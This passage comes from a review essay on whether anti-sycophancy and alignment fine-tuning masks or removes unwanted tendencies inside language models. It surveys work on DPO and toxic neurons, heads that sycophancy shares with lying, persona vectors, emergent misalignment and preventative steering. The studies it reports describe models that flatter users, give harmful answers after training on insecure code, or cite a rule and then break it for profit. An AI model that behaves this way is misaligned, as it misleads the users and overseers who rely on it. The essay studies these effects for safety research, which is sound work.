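The change may not be so close to the output. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the base model towards the preferred answers in 80 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The effect was concentrated in the middle of the model, around layer 8 of 16. Four components of the activations at layer 9 reproduced nearly all of that layer's effect, which still fits the idea that the change is small. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model whose training covered far more than a single fix.

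### Toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked out an early and concrete account of masking. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, and concentrated on its MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly it responds to the activation x, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. The function f is close to zero for negative inputs.

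Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them at the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean the two point in exactly the same direction). Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which now matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, so those neurons responded less.

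Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10 to show that the toxic behaviour was still available after DPO. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. But the same tenfold boost would probably make GPT-2 without DPO more toxic too. The experiment shows that the neurons still work after DPO, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them.

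Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested that claim in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. If DPO worked by reducing those neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
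|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. After DPO, between 52 and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Some of the neurons that contributed less point away from toxicity and had become more active. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. They left out the neurons that contributed more, which helps explain why the effect could exceed DPO's.

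Yang and colleagues still conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", because a small disturbance anywhere in the model might undo such thinly spread changes. They infer this from the pattern of the changes and do not demonstrate it by reversing them. Their results also weaken the idea that the original mechanism stays intact and is only covered over. In the two larger models and Gemma, at least five-sixths of the improvement came from outside the neurons that Lee and colleagues identified as the source of the toxicity.

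Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO spreads its changes so widely because of the divergence penalty. They contrasted their result with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks without such a penalty produced localized "wrappers" in late layers. Masking could therefore take different forms under different training methods, and a search for one form could miss another.

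### The heads that sycophancy shares with lying

Pandey makes the most detailed case for masking in sycophancy. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey begins by asking whether a model that agrees with a false claim has failed to detect the error or has detected it and agreed anyway.

Pandey compared two tasks built from different trivia questions. In the sycophancy task, a user says "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where w is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the lying task, the model judges whether a statement is true. "Lying" is a loose name, since the task concerns how the model's internal representations of true and false statements differ and requires no intent to deceive.

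For each attention head, Pandey averaged what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token when the claim is wrong, subtracted the average when it is right, and took the length of the difference. A long difference means the head's output depends heavily on whether the claim is correct. Pandey ranked the heads by this length for each task, kept the top √n of the n heads, and counted the heads on both lists. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list held 15. Two random lists of that size would share about one head (15 × 15 / 208), but these shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

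The overlap depended on both tasks involving a judgment of correctness. When Pandey replaced the lying task in Gemma with a question-answering task that didn't, only 5 of the 15 heads matched. Another method, path patching, traces effects along the connections between individual heads. In Gemma, the effects of 275 connections on the two original tasks had a correlation of 0.993.

Pandey then set the output of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, at 70% compared with 69%. Zeroing random heads with equally large output weights changed the model's answers less than a sixth as much. The shared heads therefore seem to supply a signal that the user is wrong, which the model needs in order to disagree. One could object, then, that this signal survives a fix, rather than a tendency to agree. The effect was the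 opposite in Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong claim at the start. Zeroing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points.

### Training against sycophancy

Pandey tested what a fix does to this shared signal by training Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs. The preferred answer corrected the user's opinion in the half of the prompts where it was wrong and agreed with it in the half where it was right. This balance kept the models from learning to contradict the user regardless of who was right, a problem that Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test could not rule out.

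Pandey also ran a sham version of the training, with the same prompts and number of updates but with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. Any change that appeared in both versions would be a side effect of training in general.

Pandey measured the internal signal by probe transfer, training a probe to tell from the activations whether a user's claim was wrong, then testing it on plain true and false statements. If the probe works on the second task, the two tasks share a readable signal. Before the experiment, Pandey decided to count any change in AUROC within 0.05 as negligible.

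| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after DPO | Probe AUROC before | After sham training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.648 |

The probe's score fell by 0.008 in Mistral and by 0.026 in Gemma, both within the margin. Among the published tests, this one comes close to providing the evidence required to support the masking view. It examined a real data-level fix for sycophancy that produced a large change in behaviour, controlled for the effects of training in general, and used a threshold chosen in advance.

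The size of the result is uncertain, however, partly because the test set had only 200 statements. A similar probe on untreated Gemma scored 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.89, so the uncertainty in a single score exceeds the margin of 0.05. That probe read layer 22, whereas the comparison before and after DPO used layer 14, where the signal was much weaker to begin with.

The training method also made a large internal change less likely. Pandey used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The added matrices affected only the queries and values in each attention head, and the MLP layers stayed frozen. Pandey chose the smallest intervention that reliably reduced sycophancy. The result therefore shows that a fix can work without disturbing the signal much, but a developer who trains all the weights on far more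 data might disturb it more.

This small intervention hardly changed the probe's score, but it changed the effect of the direction the probe depended on. Before DPO, removing this sycophancy direction from Mistral's activations increased the measured gap between true and false statements by 11%. After DPO, removing it reduced the gap by 18%. Pandey interprets this as a closer coupling between the two tasks.

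### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

Pandey found a similar pattern in a much larger model that Meta had already retrained. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but had different post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of heads on both of Pandey's lists fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one.

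With the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed with wrong claims about 30.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Llama 3.1. Ablating this single direction brought back most of the sycophancy that the new post-training had removed from ordinary use, which is the study's most striking result for the masking view. But Llama 3.3 still agreed much less often than Llama 3.1 with the direction removed from both, so part of the improvement did not depend on it.

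The comparison is between two whole post-training recipes. Meta changed more than its data on sycophancy, and these figures do not show which change was responsible. The counts of 57 and 51 each measure the overlap between the sycophancy and lying lists within one model, so the counts alone do not show that the same heads stayed on the lists after the update.

Pandey also compares Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a version trained with DPO. The correlation between the two tasks' head rankings stayed almost constant, at 0.846 and 0.848, but sycophancy rose by a factor of 3.6. This confirms that the shared structure persists through retraining. Because sycophancy can rise or fall while that structure stays the same, the overlap is a poor measure of the tendency itself.

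The results have several other limits. The controlled DPO experiment covers two models with at most 7 billion parameters, and both 70-billion-parameter models are versions of Llama. All the prompts had a single turn, so none tested the repeated doubt that made a model abandon its answer about the T-Rex. Agreement with opinions on contested topics used many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction, so a fix for factual sycophancy might not affect that agreement. At 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup pathways.

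### Steering a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning only masks sycophancy, steering should be able to bring it back. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose the answers to multiple-choice questions that didn't flatter the user. They also computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy and added or subtracted it at layer 13.

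The researchers measured sycophancy in two formats, with 50 test questions in each. For multiple-choice questions, the score was the probability of the sycophantic answer. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the model's replies from 0 to 10.

| Format and training | Steered against sycophancy | No steering | Steered toward sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, original model | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
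| Open-ended, fine-tuned model | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Multiple-choice, original model | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Multiple-choice, fine-tuned model | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Fine-tuning did not reduce sycophancy in open-ended replies, where the unsteered score was 0.58 both before and after. Panickssery and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize from multiple-choice training. Steering increased sycophancy in these replies at least as much after fine-tuning as before, but because the unsteered score had not dropped, this is not evidence that the fix masked the tendency.

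In the multiple-choice format the fix did work, lowering the score from 0.69 to 0.29. Steering toward sycophancy then raised the score only to 0.32, but the same steering had lowered the original model's score from 0.69 to 0.62. Its small effect after the fix therefore doesn't show that the tendency had gone. Neither format combined a fix that worked with a direction that could produce sycophancy, so the results don't show whether the fix masks the tendency or removes it. The settings were also not ideal for judging fine-tuning, since the researchers trained for a single pass through the data and did not tune the learning rate or loss.

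Panickssery and colleagues suggest a practical use for the comparison. If a small change to a model's internal representations easily triggers an unwanted behaviour, that behaviour may also appear in deployment. If the change doesn't easily trigger it, developers have a somewhat stronger guarantee against the behaviour than ordinary testing provides.

### Political partisanship

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) extends the masking view to a different kind of behaviour. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta produced through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection among sampled answers, and DPO. When asked to continue "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model wrote in the organization's voice, while the Instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

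Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. At layer 18 of the Instruct model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then ran 84 prompts through the base and Instruct models and scored each activation by its position along this direction. The scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model but only from −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct model. Tam concludes that alignment training compressed the partisan signal without removing it.

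Tam cautions that the probe learned its direction only from the Instruct model's activations, so a high or low score in the base model does not necessarily mean that its activation is partisan. The narrower range could partly reflect a general difference in how the two models represent text.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary of directions. Tam identified five features for recognizable political content, such as attacks on President Biden, by inspecting the tweets that activated them most. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in the Instruct model. The number of distinct features active across the 84 prompts also fell from 706 to 244, and the two models shared only 28% of their active features on an average prompt. This substantial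 change in representation is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment training affected only the output.

Tam steered the base and Instruct models by adding the direction of one political feature at a time. The base model's text became partisan. With the anti-Biden feature added, it called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them in a balanced way. Tam describes the link between partisan representation and output as severed, and notes that the partisan score shifted by the same amount in both models. The shifts had to be equal, because adding the same vector to any activation changes its score along a fixed direction by the same amount. The feature directions also belong to the autoencoder's dictionary, so their presence there cannot show that the Instruct model kept them.

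Earlier work that Tam cites, on the same Instruct model, provides better evidence for masking. Amplifying the full partisan direction changed the model's output and sometimes reversed its stance. In Tam's experiment, a push along the full direction moved the partisan score about eight times as far as a push of the same length along the anti-Biden feature. The Instruct model's output may therefore change under a strong push but not a moderate one, which would mean that training weakened the link between representation and output but did not remove it. Training a separate probe on the base model would help show whether the Instruct model inherited the direction that steers it.

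## The view that training data does change what happens inside

The opposing view starts from the fact that fine-tuning edits the weights a model uses to compute its answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a common error the idea that fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on a neutral core. A chat product may have a separate program that blocks some outputs, but training writes new patterns into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

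This rules out a literal mask, but the masking view doesn't depend on one. Lee and colleagues' DPO run cut GPT-2's toxicity by more than half while hardly changing its weights. The view that training data changes what happens inside a model therefore needs evidence about activations. If training data works by shifting activations related to a trait, the shift should predict the model's behaviour, and blocking the shift during training should keep the model from learning that behaviour.

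### Old features, new uses

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning creates new internal concepts or changes how existing ones are used. They applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the activations of chat models. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations about as well as the base models', even though the two differed systematically. The researchers conclude that the base model's dictionary of features stays relevant and that fine-tuning changes when each feature is active. In a case study of refusal, they found base-model features that had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model. Intervening on those features confirmed that they help produce refusals.

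*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a similar pattern for ordinary skills. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of its features at layer 25.

Feature drift is a third possible effect of a fix, besides hiding a tendency and deleting it. A model might keep a feature for "the user's claim is wrong" and learn to disagree when it is active. A probe would detect that feature equally well before and after the fix, even though its role had changed. Pandey's results on Mistral fit this description, since DPO barely changed the probe's score but reversed the effect of removing the sycophancy direction.

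### Tracking traits during training

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a way to track such changes for whole character traits. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). They found each vector by comparing activations on responses that do and don't show the trait, and used the vectors to monitor, predict and limit changes caused by fine-tuning.

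Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a closely related system with seven traits, including sycophancy and honesty. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations for each set of prompts, which they read at the last input token, before the model began to answer. The trait direction d is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, scaled to length one.

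They then fine-tuned the model and paused every ten steps to run 115 neutral prompts through it. If h₀ is the average activation before training and h_k the average at checkpoint k, the drift along the trait is

Δs = h_k · d − h₀ · d.

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (4, 3) to (5, 5). The score rises from 4.8 to 7, a drift of 2.2. The direction comes from the model before fine-tuning and stays fixed, so the score can change only if the activations change.

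Nghiem and colleagues wanted to predict emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model trained on narrow bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets. They fitted a predictor to the seven drift scores on four of the datasets and tested it on the other three. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The predictor missed 1.8% of these and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest, with an AUROC of 0.989.

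Changes in a model's internal representations therefore predict general misbehaviour well, although harmless training also causes such changes. Two Llama runs drifted about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full profile of seven scores distinguished them. The experiment tested predictions of misalignment in general, so it does not show how well drift along the sycophancy direction predicts sycophancy.

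### What corrective data does to persona features

The most direct evidence on corrective data comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From the features whose activity had risen most, they chose the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when used to steer the model.

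The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

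The researchers also tested why training would activate this persona feature. They added its direction to the original GPT-4o, changed nothing else, and measured how well the model predicted each training set. The model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad data thus activates the feature because doing so is a quick way to fit that data.

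They then took the model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on correct examples. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. By this score alone, the two corrections look almost the same.

Correcting the model with health advice and correcting it with secure code both made the features that drive misalignment less active, but after the health advice the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that corrective data from the original domain reverses the bad training more fully, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its spread.

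*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training four open models on bad data amplified persona features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and suppressed those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and lowered the rates of misaligned models to near their original levels.

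The direction in which a model moves can depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 toward a misalignment direction, while training on secure code hardly moved it. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from that direction. Nghiem and colleagues, by contrast, found that full fine-tuning and LoRA moved their models in nearly the same direction in every dangerous run on their test datasets. A measurement along one direction is therefore unreliable unless researchers calibrate it for the training method.

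Corrective data may also work less easily than it appears to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also found that sudden turns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behaviour. They did not measure persona features, so their result gives more reason to doubt the speed of the OpenAI correction than its internal measurements.

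### Supplying the trait during training

If bad data works by pushing activations along a trait direction, researchers should be able to weaken its effect by adding the same push themselves. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced with persona vectors, is based on this idea. They add the trait's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

Suppose a model fits sycophantic training answers best when its activations score 10 along the sycophancy direction, and it starts at 2. Ordinary training has to raise the score by 8. If researchers add 6 at every step, training has to change the weights only enough to add 2 more, and the score drops to 4 when the researchers stop. Adding the sycophancy vector during training should therefore leave the model less sycophantic afterwards than ordinary training would, although adding the same vector in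 ordinary steering makes a model more sycophantic.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, ran this procedure on three models using Chen and colleagues' extraction method. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy reached only 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, but 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector therefore accounts for part of what the data teaches, but in the Qwen models most of the effect remained despite the steering.

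The vectors also affected behaviors other than the ones they were labeled for. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering with the hallucination vector left hallucination at 77.3%, while the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, also tested whether it matters if a feature's direction is added or subtracted during training. They used three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,400 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one independent, and picked the sparse-autoencoder feature whose activity differed most between the two kinds. They then trained all the model's weights on 1,000 sycophantic and 1,000 ordinary answers while adding the feature's direction, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the activations.

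If the compensation account is right, a positive β should make the trained model less sycophantic than ordinary training would, and a negative β should make it more sycophantic, because the weights then have to overcome the injection as well as fit the data. Both predictions held in all three models at modest strengths. In the largest model, β = 5 lowered sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same data, a relative fall of 62%.

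Injecting random directions had little effect in the smallest model, but in the largest, strong random injections reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen feature did. This complicates the result, because a large disturbance during training can apparently stop a model from learning its data well, whatever the direction. The better evidence comes from small doses, where the difference between positive and negative injection was larger for the chosen feature than for any of three random directions in every model.

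Wang, Zou and Wu assessed the trained models by their answers to 400 prompts, with the injection switched off. They describe their explanation, that the weights learned to offset the injected vector, as a behavioural prediction, and they did not show that this happened. Their result supports the claim that this direction matters while a model learns sycophancy, but it does not show what the model's activations are like after training.

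The effects on related behaviour were uneven. In the smallest model, positive injection cut sycophancy by 43 points, but its refusal rate for harmful requests also fell by 7.1 points. When the requests came with flattery or pressure to comply, selected models trained with positive injection refused more often than those given ordinary sycophancy training. In the largest model, this recovered about 95% of the refusals lost through training on the sycophantic data.

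### Penalizing reliance on sycophancy

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire added an internal measurement to the training loss and then examined the activations. They studied the open model OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic during its DPO stage, and measured how often it abandoned its answer to a factual question when the user said the answer was wrong.

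The cause was hard to find in the data. A language model acting as a judge labelled fewer than 1% of the preference pairs as sycophantic, and more of those labels were on rejected answers than on preferred ones. Most preferred answers came from a large Qwen3 model and most rejected ones from a small one, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may have picked up the difference between the two models from many small cues. Fel and colleagues tried the obvious data-level fix, removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe scored as most sycophantic, but the model's output became only slightly less sycophantic.

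They therefore left the data alone and changed the loss. Let s be the model's preference margin, meaning how strongly it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and let v be the sycophancy direction, a difference of means. Their most successful penalty multiplies two quantities:

ν = (∇s · v)(h · v), with loss = DPO loss + λ · average(ν²).

The first factor is how fast the margin changes as the activation moves along v. The second is how much of v the activation contains. If the margin rises by 0.5 per unit and the activation has 4 units of v, then ν is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. The penalty falls to zero if the margin stops depending on v, even if the activation still contains v.

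With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept nearly all the benefits of DPO, and its sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results. Filtering the data, or subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, did little more than a lower learning rate would have.

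After training, the original sycophancy direction still distinguished sycophantic from other text, but its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe scored perfectly at every stage, so the representation had moved a little but was still fully readable. Fel and colleagues also copied the weights of five layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model, which made that model less sycophantic. This suggests that much of the change lies in a few layers, mostly just before the layer where they applied the penalty.

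The experiment is good evidence that developers can change what a model bases its preferences on without erasing the concept. It is weaker evidence about data-level fixes, because the penalty caused the change and the training data stayed the same. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training on activations falls between a penalty and a data-level fix, because it uses paired prompts as data but sets a target for the model's internal activations.

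### Alignment data before the assistant exists

Developers can also change the training data before the model becomes an assistant. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that data augmentation made gender much harder to extract when done during pretraining than when done afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model's training text included extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

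The models chose between two actions in test scenarios about deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and similar risks. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. In scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical assistant training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model with the extra documents 9%. The effect of the early data survived far more training than most later fixes involve. But a model that saw extra documents about misbehaving AI chose badly 51% of the time before assistant training and behaved better than the ordinary model afterwards. The tests compared the models' choices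 between written options and did not examine their internal representations.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can also be fragile. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

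Yet in conversation, both versions knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit anyway. Here the good tendency is the one being masked, as sycophancy is in the masking view. A small amount of later data determined the behaviour, but the effects of the earlier training were still detectable.

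### Movement and removal

A defender of the masking view can accept nearly all of this and reply that a shift along a vector does not show that a feature has been removed. A model whose toxic persona feature has become inactive still has the feature, and new data or a strong intervention could reactivate it. Feature Drift predicts this, since it holds that fine-tuning recombines features that the model keeps.

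In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions that existed before any training on bad data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

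Once the model had become misaligned, however, three edits to its weights failed to remove the disposition. After the most precise edit, misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the signal that carried it had re-formed within the directions that Nadaf had cleared. Preventing misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The results come from one model, but they suggest that it is easier to prevent a tendency from gaining control of a model's behavior during training than to remove it later. Most data-level fixes for sycophancy try to remove a tendency that the model already has.

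A model blocked from using certain internal features during training can still learn the unwanted behavior through others. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocked chosen features, but with longer training misalignment re-emerged through other directions in the same layer. Blocking a larger set of features reduced it again. Fel and colleagues found a similar problem in an image classifier that they penalized for using the background to identify birds. When they kept the penalized direction fixed, the network moved the background information to a new direction. When they instead updated the direction during training, the penalty that had worked on sycophancy made the network stop representing the background at all.

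A change in a direction is also hard to interpret because the original probe may still work afterward. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, the difference-of-means direction in Mistral-7B rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 without the penalty. To find out whether a fix has made a tendency harmless, researchers have to test what behavior the changed representation can still cause.

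## The view that decodability is the wrong test

The third view is that researchers shouldn't judge a fix by what a probe can decode afterwards. A probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses the information or is disposed to act on it. On this view, if a probe still works after a fix, that is weak evidence that the fix only masked the tendency, and if it stops working, that is weak evidence that the tendency is gone. The main arguments for this view come from research on how language models represent grammar.

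### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word depends on the surrounding sentence. The probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. With enough labelled text, a probe can memorize each word's usual tag, and its high accuracy is then poor evidence of what ELMo represents about grammar.

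To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was marginally more accurate on the real tags, but it did nearly as well on the random ones.

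Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Comparing a model before and after a fix has the same problem, since training might change how easily a probe recognizes particular prompts without changing how the model represents sycophancy.

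*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.5% on random tags, although the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. Compression is an alternative that needs less probe tuning, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

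*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a standard check. Newer controls target specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when pasted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on those. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

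A probe can predict sycophancy from the question alone, without detecting anything about deference, because a model gives up some answers under pushback more easily than others. Shuffling the labels among several conversations about the same question controls for this.

### Information the model doesn't use

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the information it decodes affects the model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measuring how much its word predictions changed. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse. Across the tests, how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected the predictions. Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect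 as one of the method's main shortcomings, because a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property without involving the model's own predictions.

Removing directions can also damage other information along them, so researchers need to compare the results with those of removing random directions. But removal at least tests the model's behaviour, which is what a developer wants to know about. Fel and colleagues' penalty, for instance, kept OLMo's sycophancy low, even though sycophancy remained perfectly decodable from the model's internal representations.

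### Three things a sycophancy probe might detect

Suppose a user writes, "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?" The model's activations might encode that the claim is false, that the user believes it, and that the model is about to agree. Researchers could call a probe for any of these a sycophancy probe, but each has different implications for a fix.

| What the probe detects | How researchers label the examples | What to expect after a successful fix |
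|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | By whether the user's claim is wrong or right | Still readable, perhaps more clearly |
| The user believes the claim | By whether the prompt contains the user's opinion or doubt | Still readable |
| The model is about to agree | By whether the model then gives way | Few examples of giving way left to test on |

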